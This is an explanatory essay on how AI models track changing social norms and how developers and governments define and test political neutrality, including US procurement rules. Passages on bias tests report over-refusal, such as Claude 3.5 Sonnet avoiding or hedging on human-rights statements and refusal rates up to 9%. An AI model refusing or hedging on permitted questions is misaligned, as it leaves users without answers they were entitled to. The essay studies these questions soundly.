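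This happened mostly because the models could no longer identify which answer expressed the other view, not because they refused. Training them only to recognise the two views restored much of the lost ability and left their default answers mostly unchanged. Companies train on many goals at once, so these one-sided experiments don't describe any commercial chatbot. But they suggest how a default that developers chose in one year could become hard for users to override a few years later.

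### Forty countries and four models

*Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) distinguishes snapshot alignment, which means matching a society's values at one date, from change alignment, which means matching how those values moved between dates. Suppose surveys put a country's acceptance of divorce at 20, 35 and 50 out of 100 in three successive decades. A model that answers 46, 48 and 50 for those decades gets the latest figure right but captures only 4 of the 30 points of change.

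The researchers used the World Values Survey, which has asked people around the world the same questions for decades. They chose 40 countries with at least three surveys between about 1999 and 2023, and ten indicators, including the importance of God, national pride, trust in other people, and whether abortion and homosexuality are ever justifiable. They asked the models to estimate how adults in each country would answer. They repeated each question ten times and averaged the estimates. Some prompts named no country, some named only the country, and some named the country and the survey year.

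The answers placed each country on a map with two axes, one of which runs from traditional to secular values. The other runs from "survival" values, which put economic and physical security first, to "self-expression" values such as tolerance, gender equality and political participation. The average country is 0.40 units from the centre of the map.

| | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.6 Flash | Qwen3.6-Plus |
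|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from latest survey (no year in prompt) | 0.177 | 0.193 | 0.153 | 0.238 |
| Countries where the latest survey is the closest match | 36% | 42% | about 57% | about 57% |
| Average lag behind the latest survey | 7.0 years | 6.0 years | 4.5 years | 4.7 years |
| Share of change captured, ten countries with a clear direction | 45% | 58% | 56% | 68% |
| Reversals reproduced, out of six | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

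The snapshots are fairly good. Naming the country in the prompt removed more than half of the models' error, which was 0.49 to 0.62 units when no country was named. The error varied more between countries than between models, with averages ranging from 0.09 for Iran to 0.40 for Thailand. Four of the five worst results were for East and Southeast Asia. Adding the year of the latest survey to the prompt made almost no difference.

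To calculate the lag, the researchers found which of a country's surveys was closest to the model's answer and counted the years from that survey to the latest one. The lag can't be negative, because there is no later survey to match, so random errors look like lag. A model that picked one of each country's surveys at random would be about 1.2 surveys behind on average and would pick the latest for about 30% of countries. Claude was 0.97 surveys behind and GPT 0.89, not much better than random, while Gemini and Qwen were about 0.7 behind. Averaged across countries, every model's answers did fit the latest survey best, so they weren't random. But some of those seven years of lag could come from imprecise answers rather than old norms.

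The latest surveys are also old. The American one is from 2017, nine years before the study came out, so a model that matched it perfectly would count as having no lag. This error makes the models look more current than they are, while the other makes them look more dated, and it isn't clear from the study which error is larger.

The models were also not behind in every respect, so a single number of years is a poor summary of their lag. Most of the countries had moved towards secular and self-expression values, so a model with outdated information should place them too far towards tradition and survival. Claude, GPT and Gemini placed countries slightly too far towards tradition, but Claude, GPT and Qwen placed them too far towards self-expression. That could mean that their answers reflect changes since the last survey, or that they attribute Western values to everyone.

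There is better evidence that models understate change. In the ten countries that moved steadily in one direction, every model captured only about half to two-thirds of the movement. Across all 36 countries that moved appreciably, the shortfall was statistically clear only for Claude and GPT. In the four countries that hardly changed, all the models showed more movement than the surveys did, though this sample is too small to prove much.

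A model can also get the direction right by predicting that every country becomes more liberal. To check for this, the researchers shuffled each model's changes between periods, so that its change for 2005 to 2012, say, was compared with the real change from 2012 to 2017. If a model's estimates tracked when a country changed, shuffling should make the match worse. It clearly did for Gemini and just barely did for Claude, but not for GPT or Qwen. In the 14 countries with four surveys, where the test is more informative, shuffling made GPT's match worse too. Qwen captured the largest share of the change but never showed any sign of tracking when it happened.

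The models did worst on reversals. India, Indonesia, Japan, Jordan, South Korea and Zimbabwe had each moved one way and then turned back sharply. The researchers counted a success if a model turned back at the same survey and covered at least half the real distance, which happened in only 4 of 24 cases. For Zimbabwe, Claude reversed direction at the right survey but covered only 19% of the distance. A model that predicts steady liberalisation would probably also miss the recent reversals in American opinion.

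This evidence shows what models report about countries when asked, but not which norms they apply in their own writing. A model could estimate Japanese attitudes to women's careers perfectly and still write a story in which every Japanese manager is a man.

### Where the delay comes from

At least three things could put a model behind, and Daryani and colleagues tested only finished models, so they can't separate them.

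Trained models carry old norms partly because their training text is old. Suppose the amount of text people write grows by 20% a year, and a developer trains on all of it equally. The average word is then about five years old when the developer stops collecting text. If growth is 5%, the average age is 20 years. A model that reproduced the average attitude in this text would be behind by the same number of years on any norm that had changed steadily. Developers don't weight all text equally, so the real figures will differ. New text can also carry old norms. *Attesting Biases and Discrimination using Language Semantics* (2019) cites a study in which modern amateur writers, both women and men, made their female characters submissive and male characters dominant.

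The training cutoff, the date when a model's training text ends, adds to the delay. This part of the delay keeps growing until the company updates or replaces the model. A chatbot that can search the web may find that a law or an official term has changed, but that doesn't necessarily change the assumptions it makes when nobody prompts it to search.

Post-training also dates a model, because raters and developers choose its defaults at a particular time. Developers can set defaults that are ahead of most of the training text, and perhaps ahead of most of the public, so post-training doesn't necessarily make a model more old-fashioned. But a default stays fixed as opinion changes, and Dierking and colleagues' results suggest that heavy training can make it hard to change with a prompt.

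| Possible cause | Experiment that would isolate it |
|---|---|
| Age of the text | Train two models with the same cutoff, one on older text and one on newer |
| Training cutoff | Repeat the same training with a later cutoff and the same mix of older and newer text |
| Fixed defaults | Compare one model's answers before and after post-training |

The experiment with novels comes closest to the first of these, although its models had already been trained on modern text. Alizadeh and colleagues compared models before and after post-training, but they counted errors about human rights and didn't test which decade a model's norms resembled. An experiment of this kind would also need to test norms that have moved in one direction. About the same share of Americans agreed in 2024 as in 2012 that men should achieve outside the home while women look after the family, so a model twelve years out of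 date would look current on that question.

The right fix depends on the cause. If fixed defaults are the main problem, a company could rewrite its guidelines and repeat the post-training without collecting new text. If the problem is the age of the text, releasing models more often won't help much, because each new model will learn from most of the same old pages.

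## What is an even-handed answer when people disagree about values?

A company that rewrites its chatbot guidelines has to decide what the chatbot should say by default about abortion, immigration or the death penalty. It can't just match public opinion, because the public is divided. Most companies aim for an even-handed answer. That takes more than giving each side equal room, because someone first has to decide which questions have more than one side.

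### Which questions are open?

In a 1986 book about American coverage of the Vietnam War, the media scholar Daniel Hallin described how journalists make this decision. He placed subjects in three spheres. In the sphere of consensus, journalists assume that all sensible people agree, so they can write that slavery was wrong without looking for someone to disagree. In the sphere of legitimate controversy, which includes subjects such as tax rates, they report each side and keep their own opinions out of it. The sphere of deviance contains views they think don't deserve a hearing, which they ignore or condemn. Balance applies only to the contested questions in the middle sphere, where a society treats disagreement as reasonable.

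Questions can move between spheres. In the 1980s, American journalists mostly ignored same-sex marriage. By the 2004 election they were reporting it as a dispute with two sides, and after the Supreme Court legalised it nationwide in 2015, many wrote about it as a settled right. In Gallup's polls, most Americans now support same-sex marriage, but most Republicans don't. A chatbot asked today whether same-sex couples should be able to marry could say yes or give the arguments on each side. The polls don't show which answer is neutral, because no particular level of support makes a question settled.

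Developers can create false balance by treating a settled question as open, for example by giving equal space to the claim that vaccines cause autism, or make the opposite mistake of treating a live dispute as settled. Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports that researchers asked a model from the Chinese company Alibaba whether the United States should keep the death penalty. The model replied that the country should abolish it, and didn't mention victims' families or the possibility that executions deter murder.

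It helps to separate facts from values. Whether executions deter murder is a factual question on which the evidence is disputed, while whether the state should ever kill a prisoner is mostly a question of values. A chatbot can report the evidence on the first and give several views on the second. But the public also disagrees about established facts. Human activity is causing climate change, for example, and a large minority of Americans don't believe it. If developers treat a question as contested whenever the public is split, their chatbots will give false balance on questions like this one. Deferring to experts avoids that problem, but it doesn't settle questions of values, such as whether the state should kill prisoners.

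### Is full neutrality possible?

In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue that a system can't avoid taking some position on a political topic. Even the ideal of neutrality favours values such as tolerance. Moderate views between left and right are also a political position, and staying silent favours whichever side is already stronger. Nobody could confirm that a system was neutral, because its effects are uncertain and its makers' intentions are hidden. Training data and human raters also introduce slants, and a model that is neutral on average can still give individual answers that are slanted.

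The point about moderates counts against a chatbot that always recommends a compromise, but not against one that describes left-wing, moderate and right-wing views without recommending any of them. The point about silence concerns effects, which are the hardest thing to equalise. According to *Embracing Contradiction* (2025), the philosopher John Rawls thought neutrality of effect was impossible. A developer can give up on equal effects and still try to treat the two sides alike.

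Fisher and colleagues don't give up on neutrality either. They borrow the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that it "can be a matter of degree" and propose eight ways to approximate it. Four apply to single answers, three to a whole system, and one to all the systems on the market.

| Level | Approximation | What happens | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Refusal | The system declines to answer | No help, even for someone who needs to know their rights |
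| Answer | Avoidance | It gives related facts but no direct answer | Confusing, and a bare fact can look like an endorsement |
| Answer | Reasonable pluralism | It presents every reasonable view | Long answers, possible false balance, and someone must define "reasonable" |
| Answer | Output transparency | It takes a side and labels the answer as slanted | The slant can still influence people |
| System | Uniform neutrality | It treats all users, and comparable topics, in the same way | No personal advice |
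| System | Reflective neutrality | It mirrors each user's politics | Reinforces what people already believe |
| System | System transparency | Its developer publishes its overall slants | Users who know about a slant can still be swayed by it |
| Market | Neutrality through diversity | Users choose among systems with different slants | Contradictory answers, and most current models lean the same way |

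Fisher and colleagues rate each approximation of neutrality on utility, safety, clarity, fairness and user agency, and none passes on all five. Uniform neutrality comes closest, failing only on user agency, but that rating seems generous. A chatbot that praised Trump and Obama equally extravagantly would be uniform even though both answers would be slanted, as Fisher and colleagues acknowledge. The levels can also conflict. Each refusal to write a political joke may look neutral on its own, but a system that refuses only the jokes about one party is biased.

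To test current models, the researchers first had to decide themselves which questions were open and which were closed. They classed 44 questions about how to vote and 48 statements based on the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights as closed, meaning they should get direct answers. They classed another 150 questions about political opinions as open, meaning they should get several views. GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, gave several views on 99.3% of the political opinion questions and responded directly to 64.6% of the human rights statements. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave several views on 68.8% of the human rights statements and avoided another 16.7%.

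By the researchers' standard, Claude was too cautious about human rights. But the declaration says, for example, that everyone has a right to medical care, and Americans disagree about whether that's true and what it would require of the government. Presenting several views is a good answer unless the question is settled, in which case it is false balance. Fisher and colleagues call their choices subjective. The labels are also uncertain, because GPT-4o sorted all the answers, including its own, and human raters agreed on only 75% of a small sample.

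### Letting each side judge

Rawls deliberately left the word "reasonable" vague. Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, suggests replacing it with a survey. People on each side of a dispute read an answer and say whether it fairly includes their view among others, not whether they agree with it. The most neutral answer has "maximum equal approval", meaning that the same percentage of each side approves of it and that this percentage is as high as possible. Stray based the idea on Wikipedia's policy that the main parties to a dispute should be able to agree that an article presents their views accurately.

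Suppose a company surveys people about four answers on the death penalty.

| Answer | Opponents who approve | Supporters who approve |
|---|---|---|
| A | 85% | 30% |
| B | 55% | 55% |
| C | 20% | 20% |
| D | 70% | 60% |

Answer A favours one side, and C satisfies hardly anyone. If both sides must approve equally, B is the best answer. But more people on both sides approve of D, so requiring equal approval would give everyone a worse answer. Stray also describes the goal as the highest approval that all sides can reach at the same time. By that definition D is best, because both sides reach 60%. The second definition is better, and it also works when one side approves of almost nothing. That is a real risk, since research on the "hostile media effect" shows that people with strong views see even careful news reports as biased against them. Stray accepts that on a subject as bitter as the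 war in Gaza, the best answer might get only 20% approval from each side.

A company could instead train its chatbot to leave everyone's opinions unchanged. Stray cites a 2024 experiment by Yujin Potter and colleagues, in which conversations with language models made people up to two percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Biden. Training could remove that effect, but the chatbot would then have to hide good arguments, or even lie, to stop people from changing their minds. Whether a shift in opinion shows bias depends on what caused it. An answer that both sides consider fair may still persuade people, and Stray sees nothing wrong with that.

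Somebody still has to decide which sides to survey. Stray would include positions that many people hold or that affect many people, and thinks it may be practical to consider only three to five groups. A chatbot needn't mention flat-earthers to most people who ask about the shape of the earth. It should give the best flat-earth arguments to a user who believes them, in the hope that the arguments for a round earth will prove more convincing. It should give them to everyone if a serious policy debate ever depended on the answer. This is at least a procedure for moving views in and out of Hallin's sphere of deviance, but it depends on an accurate count of how many people hold each view. Stray warns that people could exploit this by planting text that makes a fringe view look popular.

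### How companies test their own models

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published tests of political bias. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025) uses about 500 prompts on 100 topics taken from the main US party platforms and from cultural issues such as parenting. Each topic has five versions, ranging from charged liberal through neutral to charged conservative. The immigration prompts include the phrase "racist border militarization" in the charged liberal version and "our country is being invaded" in the charged conservative one.

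OpenAI looks for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's slant
- presenting a political opinion as the model's own
- covering one side more fully when there are several legitimate ones
- refusing to discuss politics without a good reason

Another model, GPT-5 thinking, grades each answer from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased). Two older models, o3 and GPT-4o, had worst scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. OpenAI's own reference answers also scored above zero. Charged liberal prompts made the models' answers more biased than charged conservative ones did.

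OpenAI estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses to real users show signs of political bias. The company points out that most ChatGPT responses have nothing to do with politics. If one response in a thousand were political, nearly 10% of the political ones could be biased and the overall rate would still be below 0.01%.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (November 2025) compares models' answers to 1,350 pairs of opposite requests on the same topic, such as essays in favour of the Democrats' and the Republicans' health policies. A model should give both answers similar depth, effort and quality of evidence, so it would score badly if it wrote three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other. Anthropic also measured how often each model acknowledged opposing views and how often it refused.

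| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 97% |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 94% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 66% |

The gaps among the top four are too small to mean much. GPT-5's lower score is hard to interpret because Anthropic tested it without a system prompt (the standing instructions a company gives its chatbot), while Claude had one instructing it to be even-handed. But Gemini also had no system prompt, and it came first. Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46% of its responses and Sonnet 4.5 in 35%, which Anthropic corrected from an initial 28%. Refusals ranged from almost none for Grok 4 to 9% for Llama 4.

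Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers, including its own. Anthropic checked it against GPT-5, which agreed with it on 92% of a sample, whereas human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time. This shows that the model graders are consistent, but they could share a slant. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) found in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* that models often classified neutral news articles as left-leaning, and recognised only 19.2% of "Far Left" content and 2.0% of "Far Right" content. Grading a pair of essays is a different task and may be easier, but these results are a reason to have people from both parties check the graders, as well as other models.

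### What users perceive

The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked Americans to judge the slant of AI models' answers. They put questions on 30 political topics to 24 models from eight companies, then showed participants pairs of anonymous answers. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 judgements from 10,007 people. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models leaned towards Democratic views.

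OpenAI's models seemed the most slanted, about four times as much as Google's, according to Harrison. On average, people couldn't distinguish Google's or DeepSeek's models from neutral. Elon Musk's xAI, which advertises its lack of bias, came second for left-leaning slant, but its Grok 4 did very well on Anthropic's test six months later. The difference could be because the researchers tested earlier versions of Grok, or because the two tests used different methods. A model can write equally good essays for both sides and still lean left when someone asks it a plain question.

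Telling the model to be neutral made its answers seem less slanted, particularly to Republicans, and people said they trusted those answers more. Hall warns that people may see a false answer as neutral and a true one as slanted. Cautious answers may also favour the status quo. Most of the 30 topics were disputes about values, so the study can't show how people react when one party rejects a well-supported fact.

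### When the standards give different verdicts

These methods use different reference standards. Anthropic compares how a model treats one side with how it treats the other. OpenAI compares answers with its own idea of objectivity, which includes offering no political opinion. Westwood and colleagues ask people in different camps which way an answer leans, while Stray asks them whether it includes their view.

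Imagine three chatbots that people can ask for an overview of the death penalty debate or an essay on one side. Suppose 60% of opponents and 60% of supporters say the first two chatbots' overviews include their view fairly, but only 35% of supporters say this about the third's.

| Chatbot | Matched treatment | No stated opinion | Approval on both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a fair overview and equally good essays, but adds that it would abolish the death penalty | Pass | Fail | Pass |
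| Gives a fair overview and no opinion, but writes strong essays for abolition and weak ones against it | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Gives no opinion and writes equally good essays, but leaves victims' families out of its overview | Pass | Pass | Fail |

Each chatbot passes two of the three standards, so its maker could publish only those two results and call the chatbot neutral. OpenAI's full test would probably flag the third chatbot too, because it also scores responses for uneven coverage.

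The stated opinion may be the least serious of these faults, because users can see it and allow for it, whereas someone who asks for a single essay can't tell that the model would have written a better one for the other side. Still, Fisher and colleagues cite evidence that models can influence people's political decisions even when people know the models are biased.

None of the three standards can detect false balance. If a test included one prompt to argue that vaccines cause autism and another to argue that they don't, a model would get full marks for matched treatment by arguing both equally well. Whoever picks the topics decides which questions to treat as open, and the scores don't measure whether they decided well.

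### The American rule

The US government requires the large language models that federal agencies buy to be neutral. Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which President Trump signed on 23 July 2025, sets two "Unbiased AI Principles" for these models.

The first is truth-seeking. Models must answer truthfully when users ask for facts or analysis, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.

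The second is ideological neutrality. Under the order, as quoted in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026), models must be neutral, nonpartisan tools that don't manipulate responses in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgements in a model's outputs unless these are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user".

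The exception allows a model to write a one-sided speech for an official who asks for one. It also seems to allow a slant that the user can easily see, which is much like Fisher and colleagues' output transparency. The order's principles don't specify how visible the slant has to be. A notice beside the answer would presumably be enough, but instructions published on the company's website might not be. The word "intentionally" limits the rule further. A developer hasn't obviously broken the rule if its model leans left only because of its training text, although users would see the same lean.

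In memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told agencies on 11 December 2025 how to apply the principles. The memorandum repeats both principles but leaves out the words "such as DEI". From that date, every new order or request for bids for a language model had to include contract terms on the principles. Agencies also had to update their purchasing policies by 11 March 2026 and give staff a way to report outputs that violate the principles. They should change existing contracts where practicable. National security systems are exempt, though OMB encourages agencies to apply the rules to them. The memorandum expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

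In practice the memorandum mainly requires paperwork. Vendors must supply an acceptable use policy, a summary document about the model or its data, guidance for users and a channel for complaints. Agencies can also ask about system prompts, content filters and the results of bias tests, such as those using paired political prompts. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* points out that the guidance doesn't ban any particular model. It also doesn't set a passing score or list the contested topics, so each agency has to decide what counts as a violation. An agency can end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation.

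### What agencies and vendors did next

Agencies have turned the two principles into different contract terms. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (8 May 2026) requires that a system "will not systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" by default. Contractors must test for this, with paired prompts where feasible, and fix any material bias at their own expense. The department can withhold payment if they don't.

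Taken literally, a rule against disfavouring any viewpoint would stop a system from calling a flat earth false, so the clause makes sense only alongside the truth-seeking principle. The contractor must also test for demographic bias. If its model almost never wrote about female engineers, the contractor would have to fix that without appearing to break the executive order, which counts the "manipulation of racial or sexual representation" as DEI.

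The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for much of the government, released a draft clause in March. The clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), restored the reference to DEI that OMB had left out and made contractors liable for the cost of removing a system if the agency ended the contract because they had broken the principles. A second draft in June dropped the reference, as Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains. The June draft also gave contractors written notice and a chance to fix the problem before they became liable.

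Vendors still objected. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule and called it irrational to hold a platform company responsible for models it doesn't control. CGP (2026), a contractors' coalition, similarly argued that most contractors only use or adapt another company's model, so they can't guarantee that it is neutral.

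GSA's final clause took effect on 19 October, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. It mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on encoding partisan judgements, according to Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026). Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to have the model respond factually and acknowledge uncertainty. But the government can still test the model for "unsolicited ideological content", a term that could cover almost anything, and can suspend it at any time. Some people who had commented on the drafts were relieved but worried about how the clause would work in practice, according to Will's *‘Hallelujah’* (2026).

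The Pentagon did not retreat as GSA had. Harper reports that the day after the GSA clause took effect, the Pentagon issued templates for enforcing the principles, and its head of contracting policy reminded buyers that they must comply with the White House's directives. Military buyers can adapt the wording to the risk of each purchase. A company could therefore sell the same model under three definitions of neutrality in one year.

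### Is it neutral to name a dogma?

Supporters of the order can argue that the government is only choosing what to buy. According to the White House, federal officials should be hesitant to regulate models on the private market but have a duty not to buy ones that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. Its examples include a model that refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements while doing so for other races. People with very different politics could recognise this as a failure to treat matched requests alike. The survey by Westwood and colleagues also supports their case, because Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant too.

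Critics worry about who will apply the rule. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) notes that the government is the technology industry's biggest customer, so companies will have to weigh their content decisions against the administration's wishes. A company is unlikely to build a separate model for federal buyers if it can adjust the one it sells to everyone. Supporters might cite Hall's survey, but Hall complains in *AI's Political Architecture* that the administration hasn't explained how to define or measure ideological bias, or how to avoid censorship.

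Others object to the order's treatment of diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), which the White House calls one of the most "pervasive and destructive" ideologies. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) quotes a member of Congress who describes DEI as "more than just ideals" and as the experience of millions of Americans. Americans are divided over that view.

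A defender could reply that "such as" introduces an example, and that a rule isn't biased just because it names the problem its drafters found. This is a fair defence of the ban on distorting facts or discriminating by race, which the order includes in its definition of DEI. But the definition, as quoted in the Meltzer Center's *AI Meets DEI*, also covers "incorporation of concepts like" unconscious bias and systemic racism. These concepts involve factual claims that researchers have tested with mixed results. If an official asks why Black and white Americans have different rates of home ownership, a truthful answer has to discuss the evidence on discrimination. A vendor worried about violating the second principle might leave that evidence out and so violate the first.

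The order isn't neutral by its own standard because it places one side of a live political dispute in Hallin's sphere of deviance and names no dogma from the opposing side. A model that treated every DEI policy as obviously right would make the same mistake in favour of the other side. OMB's wording is better because it bans manipulation in favour of any dogma and leaves out the examples, although officials can still apply a neutral text in a partisan way.

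### Other governments' standards

China's rules for public generative AI services, which took effect in August 2023, require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that undermines national unity or incites people to overthrow the socialist system. They also require measures against discrimination by ethnicity, belief, sex and age. A Chinese model therefore has to treat groups of people fairly, but it doesn't have to be neutral between political views. An answer that gave the cases for and against Taiwan's independence could be illegal in China, although it would be considered ordinary balance in the United States.

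The European Union's AI Act of 2024 takes a third approach, setting duties according to risk. Providers of high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applications, must check their data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination. Systems meant to influence how people vote also count as high-risk. The Act is mainly meant to prevent harm to people's rights and doesn't require an ordinary chatbot to be politically neutral, so one that openly expresses political opinions could comply.

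A company that sells one model everywhere has to reconcile these rules or vary its answers by place. Some answers already vary by language. Stray cites research in which models gave different answers when asked in Armenian and in Azerbaijani which country Nagorno-Karabakh belongs to. Adapting a model to one government's rules can also raise suspicion elsewhere. M-26-04 lets American agencies request extra information from vendors, including a list of any changes they made to comply with another government's regulations.

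## Should a system follow social norms as they change?

A company can vary its model's answers by country, and it also has to decide whether to change them over the decades. That decision depends partly on what happens when moral opinion changes.

Imagine a reference book from 1950 that describes women as unsuited to science. Most of its readers agree. Was the book biased in 1950, or is it biased only by later standards?

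Part of the answer depends only on facts, such as whether women can do science. The evidence in 1950 already included Marie Curie's two Nobel Prizes. Universities had also kept women out (Cambridge refused them full degrees until 1948), which was an obvious explanation for the shortage of women scientists. People in 1950 expected reference books to follow the evidence, so the book failed to meet a standard of its own time.

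Suppose a book accurately reports that few scientists are women, then advises schools to prepare girls for marriage instead of scientific work. This case is harder because the book's facts are right and no experiment could show that its advice is false.

Relativists think moral standards depend on the conventions of some society, so bias itself changes when conventions do. Some would judge the book by the conventions of 1950 and say the advice wasn't biased then, although the same page would be if written today. Others use the conventions of whoever is judging, and would say that readers in 1950 were right to call the book fair and we are right to call it biased.

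Realists think some moral standards hold whatever people believe. Kelly's account of bias fits this view more easily, because bias on that account involves departing from a genuine norm, not just a convention. For a realist, the advice was as biased in 1950 as it is now, but fewer people knew it.

Relativism has trouble explaining how reformers can be right. If the conventions of 1950 determine whether the book was fair, a woman who complained that it was unfair to girls was mistaken, and her complaint became correct only once enough people shared it. A relativist can reply that she was appealing to a principle her society already accepted, such as judging people by their ability. That reply works for this book, but not for a society whose deepest principles ranked women below men.

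Realists have to explain how anyone finds out what the standards are, since people in 1950 were as sure of their views as we are of ours.

A realist can still call the book biased without blaming its editors much. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, points to negligence law, which judges an action by what people could have known at the time and not by how it turned out. Großmann worries that if a bad outcome is enough to show that an AI system had the wrong aims, people can attribute almost any harm to wrong aims afterwards. The remedy is to set the target in advance. It then makes sense to judge separately whether a system met its makers' stated standard, which an auditor can check immediately, and whether that standard was any good, which may take decades to see.

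### What each view means for a designer

*The Specification Trap* (2025), a critique of giving AI systems fixed values, describes what different views of morality imply for designers. If moral realism is true, the designer's job is to estimate the moral facts, but realism doesn't identify those facts and realists disagree radically about them. If values are the product of a rational procedure, as constructivism holds, the designer should build in the procedure and not its results.

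A relativist and a realist could run the same opinion surveys for years and disagree only when opinion reversed direction, as American opinion on women in politics did between 2020 and 2024. For a relativist whose standard is American opinion, the standard changed, and a chatbot that stayed the same is now further from it. A realist treats opinion as evidence about the standard, so the designer has to ask whether people had learned something by 2024 or forgotten something they knew in 2020.

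### Five policies, tested on 1950

A company can't wait for philosophers to agree. It has at least five policies to choose from.

| Policy | Main reason for it | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the standard at a date | Everyone knows the rule, and scores from different years are comparable | The system keeps an old prejudice in use indefinitely |
| Follow surveyed opinion | The public decides, not the company | The system repeats the majority's prejudices and helps to keep them going |
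| Hold to general principles and let applications change | The aims are stable, but people can correct mistakes | The principles are so vague that the company's staff decide everything |
| Anticipate where norms are heading | Today's defaults won't look prejudiced in ten years | The forecast is wrong, and the system pushes people towards it |
| Declare the standard and let users choose | Users can see the company's choice and reject it | People get whatever bias they ask for, and most never change the default |

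Suppose someone had to choose one of these policies for a chatbot in 1950, without knowing what would happen next, and a school asked the chatbot what girls should study.

A system with a fixed standard would still recommend preparation for marriage today. One that followed public opinion might have kept doing so into the 1980s, since most Americans with an opinion still favoured traditional gender roles in 1977.

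Forecasting could have made the advice worse. American women had recently left wartime jobs in large numbers and couples were marrying younger, so someone who extended those trends would have predicted even more interest in homemaking.

The principle of judging people by ability would rule out the advice, but many people in 1950 accepted the principle and saw no conflict. Applying a principle takes judgement even when everyone agrees on the wording. Großmann cites a 2016 method for removing stereotypes from word embeddings. Its designers removed the association between "receptionist" and women but kept the one between "queen" and women. That choice seems sensible now, but designers in 1950 might have kept both associations.

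A declared standard would have helped a teacher who already doubted the advice, but not a girl whose school used the default. None of the policies works well, but stated principles and declared standards at least give people who disagree something to cite when they complain to the company.

### The trouble with following opinion

The argument for following public opinion is that nobody elected the company that runs the system to decide which norms are right. But majorities have supported slavery, and democracies limit what majorities can do to minorities. A survey of public opinion also has less authority than a vote.

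Surveys of opinion are also noisy. If a steady 51% of people support some norm, a survey of 1,000 random people will find less than 50% support about a quarter of the time. A chatbot that switched sides whenever the survey majority did would sometimes switch only because of who was surveyed.

A deeper problem is that the system can affect the opinion it follows, which Großmann calls "performative target shift." A company that surveys its own users is therefore partly measuring the effect of its product. Großmann suggests, for example, that as people spend more time with AI systems, they may become more willing to accept AI acting on its own. Experiments have already shown that skewed pictures can shift beliefs about who does a job.

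Following a group's norms also requires knowing them, and current models are not very good at learning them by watching. Wynn, Satija and colleagues (*Reading the Room*, 2026) made up 48 arbitrary rules, such as replacing "because" with "brimble", so that no model could have learned them in training. They then put a newcomer agent into a group of AI agents debating exam questions. If the newcomer broke the group's hidden rule, the others replied only "No response."

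An agent that could look back at past debates mostly failed to learn the rule, even when it ran on a leading model. Extra components for inferring norms helped, but agents also copied habits that had nothing to do with the rule. In one test, the rule was to include a particular symbol, and group members also happened to use another symbol and the words "side" and "velmish". One component's summary of the rule required all four. Penalising unnecessary copying didn't stop it.

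A system that learned a profession's norms this way might pick up its members' slang and prejudices along with the rules they would defend. The experiment may understate what models can do in practice, because Wynn and colleagues withheld explanations, which people often give for real norms.

### Value-lock

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) made the best-known argument against keeping a system's norms fixed. They warn that as social movements produce new norms and language, technology built on language models may keep "older, less-inclusive understandings" in use, a risk they call "value-lock".

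As the Black Lives Matter movement grew, Wikipedia's coverage of shootings of Black people became fuller and faster. Editors also wrote and updated articles about earlier shootings, so the movement changed the record of the past too. A model trained before these changes would have learned from the older record.

Filtering training data can also exclude new language. The developers of one large training set discarded every page that contained any of about 400 words, most of them related to sex. Bender and colleagues point out that this reduces the influence of online spaces that LGBTQ people built for themselves, because the filtered words include "twink". A model can't learn that people have reclaimed a word if developers remove the pages where those people use it.

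Part of the argument is out of date. In 2021, Bender and colleagues doubted that even large companies could afford to retrain their models often enough to keep up. Companies now replace their models often, but recent models still seem to lag behind the latest surveys.

The phrase "less-inclusive" also implies that norms become more inclusive over time. Some American attitudes have moved the other way since about 2021, so a model locked to that year could be more inclusive than the public is now. People who dislike the recent shift might welcome the lock. They presumably objected to the values in older models, and treated the age of those values only as a sign that they might be objectionable.

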